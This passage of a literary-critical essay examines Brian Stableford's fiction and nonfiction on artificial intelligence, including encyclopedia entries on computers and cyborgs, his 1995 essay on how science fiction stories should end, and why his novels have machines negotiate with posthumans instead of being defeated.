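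Stableford's encyclopedia *Science Fact and Science Fiction* (2006) is about how science has driven science fiction and, to a lesser extent, how the fiction has influenced science. The publisher's description doesn't indicate his opinions on AI. A reference book is an awkward place to look for them anyway, because its entries mainly report what other people have written. An encyclopedist can record that many writers have imagined machines taking over, for example, without sharing their expectation.

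The same caution applies to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, a separate work to which Stableford contributed from its first edition in 1979. Its entries *Computers* and *Cyborgs* have his initials and Langford's, but the current versions date from 2025, after Stableford's death, and don't show who wrote which sentence.

*Computers* does make one judgement that bears on the novels. It describes stories about self-aware computers as exercises in "machine existentialism" that "inevitably tend to the anthropocentric", meaning that humans who imagine a machine's inner life will tend to make it resemble their own. This criticism of fiction leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. It fits the navigator rather well. The navigator dreads being alone, wonders whether it has gone mad and finds its job cramped, as a human driver in the same position might.

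*Cyborgs* distinguishes people with medical devices, such as pacemakers, from people modified to do a particular job and people redesigned to live in an alien environment. Some of the last group change so completely that their humanity is in doubt. The entry singles out C. L. Moore's "No Woman Born" (1944) and Algis Budrys's *Who?* (1958) for their treatment of people in mechanised bodies, who must re-establish their identity after losing everything familiar. Gray raises a similar problem for a machine when he tells the navigator that it would not be itself in a starship.

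*Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an unsigned survey on a blog, helps to show how far Stableford's machines depart from tradition. According to the survey, writers after the Second World War often imagined AIs with enormous powers of calculation and a childlike innocence, who needed a human confidant to explain emotions to them. The navigator partly fits this type, since it asks for company and discusses fear with Gray. But it also looks after him, and its question about his book is shrewder than he realises. The survey adds that by the end of the century most writers assumed that the future would soon pass into the custody of AIs, if people tolerated them at all. By contrast, in Stableford's future, more than a thousand years from now, the machines are strong enough to threaten a war, but posthumans are still strong enough to be a party to it.

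### Why the machines are not simply defeated

Stableford published his essay *How Should a Science Fiction Story End?* in *The New York Review of Science Fiction* in February 1995, and it won the Science Fiction Research Association's Pioneer Award the following year. Summarising the argument in a review for *Strange Horizons*, the critic Paul Kincaid explains that most popular genres come with an ending already implied. In a crime story somebody solves the crime, in a war story one side wins, and in heroic fantasy the king regains his throne. Even an author who refuses to reveal the murderer relies on readers expecting to find out.

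Science fiction has no such ending of its own. A writer can borrow the plot of a crime or war story, but that plot tends towards the ending usual in its genre. Stableford told Morgan that such "normalising" endings were morally and logically fatuous in serious science fiction. The moral objection is presumably the one that made him wary of thrillers. He did not explain the logical objection in the interview, but it is easy to infer, since destroying one laboratory does not make people forget what they learned there.

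The argument counts against the familiar plot in which machines become conscious and rebel, people switch them off, and life returns to normal. That ending treats the existence of a new kind of mind as a crime to be solved. *The Omega Expedition* fits the essay well because its people and machines negotiate instead, so the machines remain and everyone has to live in a changed world. The end of the 1995 novella also fits. A disaster story would normally stop with Gray's rescue, but the novella goes on to the news of the organisms that consume all other life.

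However, the essay explains why Stableford would not want to get rid of the machines, but not why he would have them talk. The novel could also avoid restoring normality by having the machines win, merge with the posthumans, or leave. *Computers* describes John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), in which a benevolent machine says goodbye to humanity so that people will not stagnate by depending on it. A treaty might even restore normality, if the two sides went back to ignoring each other. The novel also still has a conventional monster in the Afterlife.

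A better explanation comes from what Stableford told Björklind about vampires. He admired modern novels that explored without prejudice how vampires would see themselves and human beings. For *The Empire of Fear* he devised a biochemistry of vampirism, decided that such powerful and long-lived creatures would rule the world, and rewrote history accordingly. Rebellious machines, like vampires, are an old figure of menace. An author who asks what they want, as Stableford asked about vampires, is likely to end up with characters whose interests make bargaining possible.

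### Consciousness, merging and conflict

The fiction treats machine consciousness differently over time, and the nonfiction gives no clear answer on whether it is possible. The navigator mentions the question as unsettled, while *The Omega Expedition* takes self-aware machines for granted. This does not show that Stableford had made up his mind in between. He worked out the biology of his vampires in detail without believing in them, so the care he took over an idea in a novel doesn't indicate how likely he thought it was. The closest the nonfiction comes to addressing the question is the remark about anthropocentric stories, and he may not have written that remark.

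The fiction leaves open whether people should merge with machines. The Cyborganizers want people to do so and Gray resists them, while the self-aware machines of the last novel are an independent power. In the 1999 essay, Stableford teased the admirers of cyborgs, but his complaint was that biotechnology had not been considered as fairly.

Stableford came closer to the novels when he discussed tools. Haldane had left cooking and clothing off his list of great biological inventions, but Stableford thought they were the most fundamental of all. To cook and make clothes, people had to domesticate fire and develop the tools that trained hand, eye and brain together. In the novels, Gray's history gives tools a similar place, except that he thinks people invented them to fight death. Both men treat tools as the result of a more basic effort to stay alive and comfortable. This similarity concerns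 only the origins of humanity, and neither argument rules out a later merger of people and machines. Stableford's argument makes it harder to object that machinery is foreign to human nature, since he thinks people became what they are partly by using tools.

The novels make conflict between people and machines a serious danger. *Computers* confirms that fear of a takeover has strongly influenced fiction, but it also lists writers, such as Frederik Pohl in *Man Plus* (1976), for whom a takeover might not be a bad thing. These stories are not forecasts. Stableford pointed out in 1999 that inventions go wrong in stories far more often than they go right because a plot needs tension, and the threat of war in *The Omega Expedition* may be there for that reason. When he asked writers in his essay to give up pessimism "in this particular instance", he meant biotechnology, so the essay doesn't show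 that he was optimistic about machines.
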